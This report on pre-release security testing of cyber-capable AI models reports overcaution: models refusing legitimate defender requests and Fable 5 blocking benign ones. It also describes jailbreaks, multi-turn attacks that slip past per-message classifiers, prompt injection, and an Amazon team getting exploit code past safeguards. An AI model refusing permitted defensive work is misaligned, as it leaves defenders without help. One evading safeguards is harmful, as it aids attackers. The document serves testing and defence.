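# Using security professionals' feedback before release to limit an AI model's hazardous cyber uses

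## Background: cyber misuse, safeguards and who is asked to test them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read program code, find flaws in it and write exploits, which are code or a series of steps that use a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. These abilities help both people who repair software and people who break into it. Before releasing such a model, a developer often asks outside security professionals to examine it. Some try to make the model or its protections fail (external red teaming). Others try the model on their ordinary defensive work and report what helped, what it wrongly declined and what worried them (defender feedback). The developer may then change the model, its protections or who can use it.

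Red teaming is much older than language models. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and date its use in computer security to the US National Security Agency in the 1980s. They argue that the exercise is only for show unless someone records, ranks and fixes each finding, then checks that the fix has not caused a new problem.

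The matter became pressing because the models improved so fast. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the company's best model scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles in breaking into systems, in August 2025, and that a successor scored 76% that November. A year later, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were zero-days, meaning that the software's maintainers did not know about them and no fix existed yet. These are OpenAI's own counts, but the Firefox figure has some outside support because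 Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed the flaws as high severity and has begun to release fixes.

### Why attackers and defenders ask for the same thing

A port scan is about the most harmless example of a task that both defenders and attackers perform. A computer on a network has numbered ports, and each program that accepts connections, such as a web server or a remote login service, listens on one of them. The scan tries the ports in turn and lists those that respond. Network administrators run it to find forgotten services that should be switched off, and intruders run it to find the same services. If both ask a model to write the scan or explain its results, their requests may be identical, and the correct answers will be too.

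Such requests are called dual-use, and more dangerous requests pose the same problem. For example, a maintainer may want proof that a flaw is exploitable before dropping other work to fix it, and an attacker needs the same proof.

A model could limit misuse by declining all cybersecurity requests, but this would also deny help to defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack), 34.3% of those for malware analysis and none of those for reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the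 rest. They also refused students who said they had permission more often than students who did not say so (21.8% against 11.6%).

Those percentages come from 2024 models and are now out of date. The researchers also counted vague, generic answers as refusals, along with flat denials. But many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

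Refusing by topic also lets misuse through. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, introduced in different words. All three refused one and complied with the other. The researchers, most of them at the security company Irregular, argue that a developer should judge a request by its technical content. Their running example is a request to scan a private codebase. Looking for syntax errors doesn't help an attacker, while looking for security flaws helps a little. Writing an exploit for each flaw is the main technical work of an attack, and a model that also finds exposed targets and runs the exploit against them does nearly all of the attack. A developer could set the refusal boundary, the line between what a model answers and what it declines,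 at any of these steps. A filter that reacted to the word "vulnerabilities" would treat the last three steps alike.

Linder and colleagues had security practitioners grade requests on four further properties: the harm an attack could do, the expertise the answer shows, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. They present the result as organised expert judgement and don't claim that it is an objective measurement.

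Campbell and colleagues want models to take a user's authority into account, but Linder and colleagues told their graders to ignore stated purpose because anyone can state one. Both positions are tenable if the evidence of authority comes from outside the conversation, for instance from a check on who holds the account.

### Three questions, and who can answer them

Developers ask outside experts what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether those safeguards block legitimate work. Knowing the answer to one of these questions helps little in answering the others. For example, a model that refused every security question would get a perfect score on a test of its safeguards but would be useless to a hospital under attack.

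The first question calls for a capability evaluation, usually with the safeguards reduced or switched off, since a refusal would otherwise look like inability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, prescribes testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds and has the best supporting tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company has run internal cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the model can do.

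The people to ask are offensive security researchers, who find flaws and write exploits for a living, including the penetration testers whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. They can tell whether an exploit works or only looks plausible, and whether a flaw is new. They can also judge uplift, which is how much closer a user gets to a result with the model than with the other means available to them. But a specialist's estimate may not hold for a beginner, because help that saves an expert an afternoon might make an attack possible for a novice, or might be useless to them.

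A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections hold. It requires people skilled at making AI systems misbehave, who need not be exploit writers. OpenAI describes hiring expert red teams to get past all its defences together, as a determined and well-funded adversary would. The most serious finding they can report is a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards across a range of prohibited requests. OpenAI once relied on a simpler check, repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It dropped that approach as flawed in the 2025 framework, presumably because standard tests use plainly worded questions and an attacker would not.

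Only working defenders and incident responders (the specialists who take over once an intruder is inside) can report with authority on over-refusal, the declining or blocking of legitimate requests. They know which alarming requests are routine and how much harm a refusal can do during an attack. Of the three questions, this one has had the least formal standing. OpenAI's framework provides for outside capability evaluations and outside stress-testing of safeguards, where the company judges them warranted and suitable testers are available, but it makes no matching provision for over-refusal. In December 2025, however, the company announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced defenders to advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse.

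Industrial-control specialists secure the equipment that runs power stations, waterworks and factories, and they have knowledge that the other groups often lack. Majumdar and colleagues would have technical teams handle flaws in the model and specialists in the field concerned assess real-world impact. In an example from Linder and colleagues, a user asks for some changes to a hospital's backup power system. Most of them read like maintenance, but one would delay the switch to emergency power under a certain condition, and patients could die. Someone who had only tested websites might well miss it. OpenAI has since included targeted oversight for critical infrastructure in the safeguards on GPT-6 Cyber, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

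### What a developer can change in response

OpenAI acknowledges that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse without severely harming defensive work, so it uses several protections together. It can change any of them in response to feedback from security professionals.

The protection closest to the model is its training. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely, and they can make it stricter or more permissive. For instance, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less often on certain higher-risk dual-use tasks.

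Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that flag or block suspect requests, outputs or activity. When one flags something, the developer may withhold the answer, pass the request to a weaker model or send the case to a human reviewer. A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the model, which makes it a natural choice for a quick fix. Monitoring looks for patterns in an account's activity over a longer period, so it can catch an attack that a user has spread over many individually innocuous requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that judging requests one at a time will miss such attacks, however good the judgement.

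Other measures depend on who the user is. Account checks establish users' identities and make it harder for banned users to return under new names. They also let a developer offer trusted access, which gives verified users capabilities the developer blocks for the general public. OpenAI's version, Daybreak, has tiers.

Last, the developer can delay a release or withhold it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI limited the cyber abilities of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses.

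"Before release" can therefore mean before anyone outside the developer and its testers has the model, or while a few users try a permissive version before the developer widens access. GPT-6 Cyber went first to select Daybreak customers, and the remaining approved customers in its most permissive tier are to follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI counts such a staged rollout as a safeguard, provided that it monitors the early users for abuse.

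### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Developers also set capability thresholds in advance, the points at which stronger protections are required. A threshold describes what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. Both concern severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

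Under the framework, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating either "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (hardened targets are ones their owners have taken care to protect) or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model can also reach Critical in two ways. The first is to find zero-days "of all severity levels" and turn them into working exploits, with tools but no human help, across many critical systems that are in real use and well protected. The second is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user gives it only "a high level desired goal".

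OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, and the 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must be. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI's published report on the models' tests, risks and safeguards, describes capabilities that fall between the two levels. The family's two most capable models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out an autonomous attack from start to finish on hardened targets.

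The definitions leave room for judgement about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "reasonably hardened" system is. OpenAI's own descriptions of the levels vary. In December 2025 it described High as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The first of these abilities is close to the framework's definition of Critical, which differs in the number of systems and the absence of human involvement.

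Vague terms are one reason to consult people who know what a well-defended system looks like. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited expert assessments and internal test results when it announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI confirmed that level weeks later. But outside experts only advise. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. Leadership can also decide without a recommendation, and the board can reverse its decisions.

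## How outside cyber testers are briefed and their findings graded

An outside expert's findings depend heavily on choices the developer makes before testing starts, such as which questions to ask, which version of the model to hand over and what the testers must write down. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made those choices at the time. It covers every kind of risk and describes practice from before the cyber campaigns of 2026. OpenAI's summary, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), gives the campaign for the o1 models as the latest example. It lists resistance to jailbreaks, attack planning, the natural sciences and AI research among that campaign's subjects, but not cybersecurity.

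### From scope to repeatable test

A campaign begins when OpenAI's staff draft its scope. They do this because they have seen the early test results and know where they expect the model to have improved. They work out who might use the model to harm whom, and turn the answers into questions for the testers. The cybersecurity questions cover what the model makes possible in attack and defence, and where it changes the speed, accuracy or cost of the work, or the expertise required. Topics include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and spear phishing (sending fraudulent messages tailored to one victim). Testers can then narrow or widen the scope, and they should have a real say in it because staff who have never broken into a network may not know which step usually holds an attacker up.

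Developers choose testers according to the scope of the testing. OpenAI prioritised cybersecurity, the natural sciences and signs of autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, but focused more on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Candidates include individual experts, academic groups and firms that specialise in red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers often have research or business interests of their own, and that early access may give them an unfair advantage. For example, a security firm might use a model weeks before its competitors.

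Next, the developer chooses which version to hand over. Ahmad and colleagues describe four kinds of access, each with a drawback.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | It is awkward to use and may understate the finished model's abilities |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards, such as trained refusals | Whether the refusals hold, and what later training has added | It doesn't show how well protected the released product will be |
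| Unreleased model with its surrounding protections | Whether protections outside the model also hold | It may lack the detection and enforcement that follow release |
| Released product | How everything works together, including action against accounts | Users already have it |

OpenAI has since worked around the drawback in the top row. In 2025 it gave outside biologists a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses requests, as its Preparedness Framework prescribes.

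The written instructions describe the model, any safeguards, the priorities and the format for reports. They may let testers explore freely, or assign them areas to test and attackers to imitate. The interface also affects what testers can learn. A programming interface lets them run many attempts by script, the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see, and a feedback platform can let them compare several answers side by side. A cyber tester with only a chat window would learn little about a model that customers will connect to a command line.

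Testers then document what they find, usually by submitting the prompt and response (or the whole conversation) with a category, a risk level and the reasons for it. Ahmad and colleagues expected this format to need more detail as models began to call other tools. In a cyber finding, for instance, the commands the model ran and their effects may matter more than anything it wrote to the user.

After the campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the response broke it. If no policy applies, they must write one or change what they want the model to do. If testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, the company decides.

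The last step is to turn findings into tests that staff can repeat with little effort. With DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in how the system handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like some of the testers' own, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. OpenAI could then run the same test on later versions.

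The 2024 procedure ends there, with no step for returning the repaired system to the person who found the fault. Ahmad and colleagues do write, however, that red teaming needs outside thresholds and some accountability for the risks it uncovers.

### What later system cards add

By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI was running external campaigns specifically to test cyber safeguards. According to that model's system card, OpenAI gave testers priority misuse prompts and rubrics, which list what to look for when scoring a response. The testers also made longer attempts in which the model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps. OpenAI checked later configurations of the safeguards against jailbreaks from earlier in the campaigns, and it reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak these testers had found. That result covers only known attacks from those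 campaigns. UK government testers, working separately, could not verify that a failure they had found was fixed.

The GPT-5.5 card also describes asking experienced defenders where the safeguards might block legitimate work. None of the cybersecurity questions in the 2024 paper covered this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests, which rerun old failures on a new version of a model to check that they have not come back. A developer can pass such a test by training the model on the attacks in it, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that it had not used in training. In another test, attackers that OpenAI had also kept out of training could read each answer and adapt, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt within a set budget.

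That is a much harder standard to meet than an average. If a model resisted 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, it would resist all 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each answer. These tests used automated attackers against the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in use, so they complement human testing of the whole system but can't replace it. OpenAI also measured refusals of harmless requests, and reports that Astra resisted attacks better than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless requests.

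### Grading the request before the response

Testers need an agreed way to rate how serious a finding is. Ahmad and colleagues mention scales such as low, medium and high but don't define the levels. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains the rules used at Scale AI, which tests models for developers, businesses and public bodies. Scale writes two standards before testing begins. The first lists eight kinds of attacker capability to test, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The second covers how to score the results.

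Graders first score the "request posture", meaning what the user asked for. They score it from the prompt alone, before reading the response, because the response can make the request seem more or less malicious than it was.

Graders then score uplift by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user given an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while a user given working code needs only the target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as supplying the tool.

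The two scores together give a severity of P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give for its response to count as a failure. When a request names a victim, describing a method is enough. A response to a defensive question fails only if it contains something like working attack code.

A finding's grade can depend on what the user asked for as well as what the model produced. In an example from Oathout and colleagues, a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

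The example also shows a weakness in the rubric. Scale's graders, like those in Linder and colleagues' study, disregard cover stories such as a claim to be a penetration tester. But the claim "this is my own code" is just as easy to invent, and here it lowers the severity. An attacker who wants the scanner only has to leave out the target. If a developer fixed critical findings and put off medium ones, attackers might therefore still be able to get the tool. Defenders, however, could object that they need a scanner for their own code and that providing one shouldn't count as a failure. The rubric helps graders rate a conversation consistently, but it can't settle which requests the model should refuse.

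Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Its testers write four requests on the same topic, with different levels of risk, and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. For scanners, the requests might be to explain how one works, to run one on the user's own project, to write one for any website, and to use one against a named company. A model that treated all four the same would be ignoring the risk, and if it refused them all, it would be reacting to the topic alone.

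### Scale's test of six models

In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts that covered all eight capabilities and all 20 tactics. A language model judged the responses, marking a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

The worst result came from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 810 of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that a closed model protects nobody by refusing to explain port scanning, because an attacker can use a more permissive model. That argument is convincing for basic help but weaker for the most advanced work, where the open model may accept the request but be unable to produce an exploit that runs.

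Each prompt was a single message, so the test could not detect an attack spread over several. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), who also work at Scale, had already raised this problem in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, arguing that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable over longer conversations. They recommend that testers copy what real attackers can do and examine the whole system, including its monitoring and its ability to ban users. They also recommend testing each safeguard separately, because two safeguards that miss the same attacks may be no better than one.

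Using a language model as the judge is another limit, because it can recognise code that looks specific and hostile but can't establish that the code works just by reading it. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, then asking cyber experts whether the results are dangerous, but their September figures come from a quicker method. The figures also don't measure over-refusal.

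Scale has a commercial interest in this work. Scale AI's *Strategic Projects Lead, Red Team*, a job advertisement, describes partnerships with major model developers. The role includes turning one-off projects into continuing work and helping shape how the company presents its public benchmarks to customers. Those customers may include some of the closed developers that did well in the test. Scale's commercial interest does not easily explain a gap as wide as that between 44% and under 1%, but an outside group with no clients among the developers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figures.

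The study of refusals at the student defence competition, which supports defenders' complaints, also came from Scale Labs.

### How OpenAI sorted the ChatGPT agent findings

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a red-teaming campaign that shows how a developer sorts testers' reports. The agent could browse the web, run code and use a customer's connected accounts. Sixteen experienced red teamers, each with a doctorate relevant to biosafety, tried to defeat its safeguards against biological weapons. The campaign was not mainly about cyber misuse, and OpenAI rated the agent below its High level for cybersecurity, but the sorting procedure would suit cyber findings equally well.

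The testers made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 cases of over-refusal. Each of the 179 submissions came with a rubric tied to OpenAI's account of how someone might build a weapon, and 16 submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either patched each of the 16 or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

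OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 16 fell into each group, so at most 16 of these high-scoring submissions led to a repair. Its account of the campaign also gives no outcome for the 25 reports of over-refusal.

Other organisations tested for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page to take control of an agent. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. VentureBeat gave a simpler account, describing the 110 submissions as a mixture of biological attacks and prompt injections and counting the 16 as a share of the 110.

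VentureBeat also presented a rise from 82% to 95% on one prompt-injection test as an improvement that followed the red teaming. In the system card, the 82% is for a GPT-4o version of Operator, an earlier browsing agent, and the 95% is for ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent scored slightly lower than a newer version of Operator on one test of resistance to data theft (78% against 80%) and clearly lower on another (67% against 75%). OpenAI would have needed to run the same test on the same product before and after the repairs to show that testers' findings had improved the agent.

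There is better evidence that some findings became tests. OpenAI used the red teamers' prompts to measure how often the agent responded safely because of its training alone. It did so 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the earlier o4-mini. To test the automated monitor that reviewed biology conversations, OpenAI included jailbreaks that a previous version had missed and borderline cases. The monitor caught 84% of the dangerous examples in this deliberately difficult set, but about 35% of its alarms were false. OpenAI chose this balance, accepting that the monitor would sometimes block safe work.

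The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. It had access to OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' reasoning, which an ordinary attacker would not see. OpenAI patched against all seven attacks and said it would give the institute the updated system for further testing.

According to OpenAI, a team of cybersecurity specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to the agent and red-teamed it after its release. They looked for security flaws in the agent itself, which is a separate question from whether it would help a user attack someone else.

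Fixing a vulnerability also changes what can be learned from the original finding. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that after OpenAI fixed the reported vulnerabilities, it was unclear how hard the next one would be to find.

### One finding from report to retest

The following finding is invented. It combines the documentation that Ahmad and colleagues describe, Scale's rubric and the repair process in the ChatGPT agent card, with some details added to fill the gaps.

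A penetration tester spends two days with an unreleased coding agent, whose developer has set up a copy of a named company's server in an isolated laboratory. The agent refuses when she asks for an attack on the company's server, but during a longer session it gives her all the parts of a working exploit for that server.

The tester's report includes the whole conversation, the commands the agent ran and their results. She records the model version and which safeguards were on, so that staff can later tell whether the problem was fixed deliberately or disappeared by accident in a new version. She rates the risk as high and explains why.

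A grader first reads only the user's messages, sees the named target and gives the request the most serious posture rating. He then reads the agent's answers together. No single answer contains the exploit, but together they leave the user almost nothing to add. A security researcher confirms in the lab that the code works, and the grader rates the finding's severity as P0.

The developer's repair team reproduces the failure in six of ten attempts and looks for the layer that failed. The model helped when its training should have made it decline, and the classifier passed each answer because it checked them one at a time. The policy already prohibits this kind of help, so it doesn't need rewriting. The team assigns the finding to a named engineer who works on the classifier, with a deadline before release. If the tester had instead reported that the agent refused to examine her client's server,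 the finding might have gone to the people who write the policy.

The engineer changes the classifier so that it examines the whole conversation. The team records the model's own failure as a separate task because retraining will take longer.

Colleagues build a regression test from the original conversation, 40 variations on it and 60 legitimate requests that resemble it, such as those from administrators checking their own servers. They withhold half the variations from the engineer so that she can't tune the classifier to them. Her first version blocks every attack but also 15 of the legitimate requests. She narrows it until it blocks only two of those while still stopping every attack. The developer will run this test on each later version.

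For the retest, the tester receives the configuration the developer intends to release. She repeats her original attempt, which fails, then spends a day looking for a way round the repair and finds one that the variations hadn't covered. The developer reopens the finding, postpones the release by a week and changes the classifier again. The developer also adds her new conversation to the regression test and reruns the legitimate requests. The tester spends another day on the system without getting the exploit, and she signs off the repair.

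## Claude Mythos Preview: access limited to defenders in place of a general release

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to offer it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could look for flaws in important software. This was a much stronger restriction than the one in the invented example, where the developer released its model a week late, with a repaired classifier.

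### What the tests found

Anthropic's staff had been using early versions of the model since 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it solved all 35 capture-the-flag challenges from a public set on all ten attempts, so the set was now too easy to be informative. Anthropic learned more from tests on real software. In one, staff gave the model 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox 147 browser and asked it to turn one into a working exploit. Over many attempts, it exploited four separate flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, could exploit only one, and not reliably. The task was easier than a real attack on a Firefox user because Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in a later version and the test left out the sandbox that normally confines an intruder who gets into the browser.

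The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Maintainers have patched that flaw and the others that Anthropic used as examples. Outsiders could not check the total because Anthropic was withholding details of many other flaws until fixes were ready.

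The UK government's AI Security Institute published the fullest outside results after the launch, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a practice network for simulated attacks) that the institute had built. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

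Nobody was defending the practice network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. In the system card, Anthropic treated a failure on an industrial range as a sign that the model's progress had limits. The institute was more careful, noting that the model got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of Cooling Tower and might still be good at attacking industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version had since completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6, ahead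 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Anthropic said it withheld the model from general release mainly because of its cyber abilities, and that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. The company noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, did not require this decision.

It is unclear how much the outside testers influenced this decision. Anthropic attributed it to the findings of its own testing, and mentioned outside results only as part of its overall risk assessment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that in March Anthropic accidentally made public a draft post describing the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. The outside results may only have confirmed what Anthropic already believed.

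### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as penetration testing and searching for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

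Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners were to share what they learnt with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

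Anthropic also gave the partners access without the blocking it planned for the public. Its classifiers covered three kinds of activity: prohibited uses that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing computer worms; high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits; and ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers flagged all three when partners used the model, but did not stop it from answering. In a public model, Anthropic intended to block prohibited uses altogether and high-risk dual use in many or most cases. It relied on vetting partner organisations beforehand to prevent misuse, and on detecting it afterwards.

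### Repairing software and advising on the model

With this kind of early access, partners can repair their own software before attackers have a similar model. They can also tell the developer how the model or its safeguards should change. Anthropic has published much more evidence of partners' repairs than of their advice.

On 22 May, the company reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

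Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it counts repairs. The 10,000 figure counts discoveries, and Anthropic gave no total for those the partners had fixed. It also didn't say who rated their severity, which can make a large difference. When Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of those. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating.

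There is little evidence that partners' advice changed the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) says that conversations with the software industry and governments informed how the company expanded the programme. Anthropic planned to shift its support from finding vulnerabilities towards disclosing and fixing them, and to make its reports easier for open-source maintainers to act on. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic also began offering other trusted security teams the tools that it and its partners had built. These are all changes to the programme around the model, and neither post mentions a refusal rule, classifier or training change that Anthropic made because a partner asked for it.

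The terms of access may be part of the reason. Since the classifiers never blocked partners, the partners couldn't report which legitimate requests the classifiers would wrongly block. Anthropic could have estimated this from what the classifiers flagged, because it knew these users were vetted defenders. If it did, it did not report the result in either post.

### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5

Anthropic wanted to try its new safeguards first on a weaker public model, where a failure would do less harm. It chose Claude Opus 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. Security professionals whose work the safeguards disrupted could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's form of trusted access.

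On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public. On 2 June, it wrote that it had not yet developed them. On 9 June, it publicly released a model this capable, Claude Fable 5.

This reversal is less abrupt than it looks, because Fable 5 does not give the public Mythos-level help with hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests, including some about cybersecurity, to a less capable model. That model is Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledged in the new system card that Fable 5 performs similarly to it on cyber tasks. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, so Anthropic in effect kept the model's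 cyber abilities for defenders while releasing the rest.

Fable 5 was also stricter than Anthropic had planned in April. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers blocked ambiguous requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, as well as clearly harmful ones. They also blocked some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made larger than at any earlier launch. In the month before release, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It did not explain what the trial with Opus 4.7 had contributed.

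Fortune (2026) reported that Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards might initially block some benign requests. The company's early data showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, without passing anything to the weaker model. This figure offers defenders little reassurance, because if few sessions involve security, the safeguards could block nearly every security request and the figure could still reach 95%.

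### Why Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationalities in time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order gave no details, but Anthropic later explained that it followed a report on Fable 5's cyber safeguards by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could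 write the same demonstration.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own teams had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, and the Amazon technique was not one either.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report, and says it stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its controls on 30 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described this as the end of an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned the next day, 1 July.

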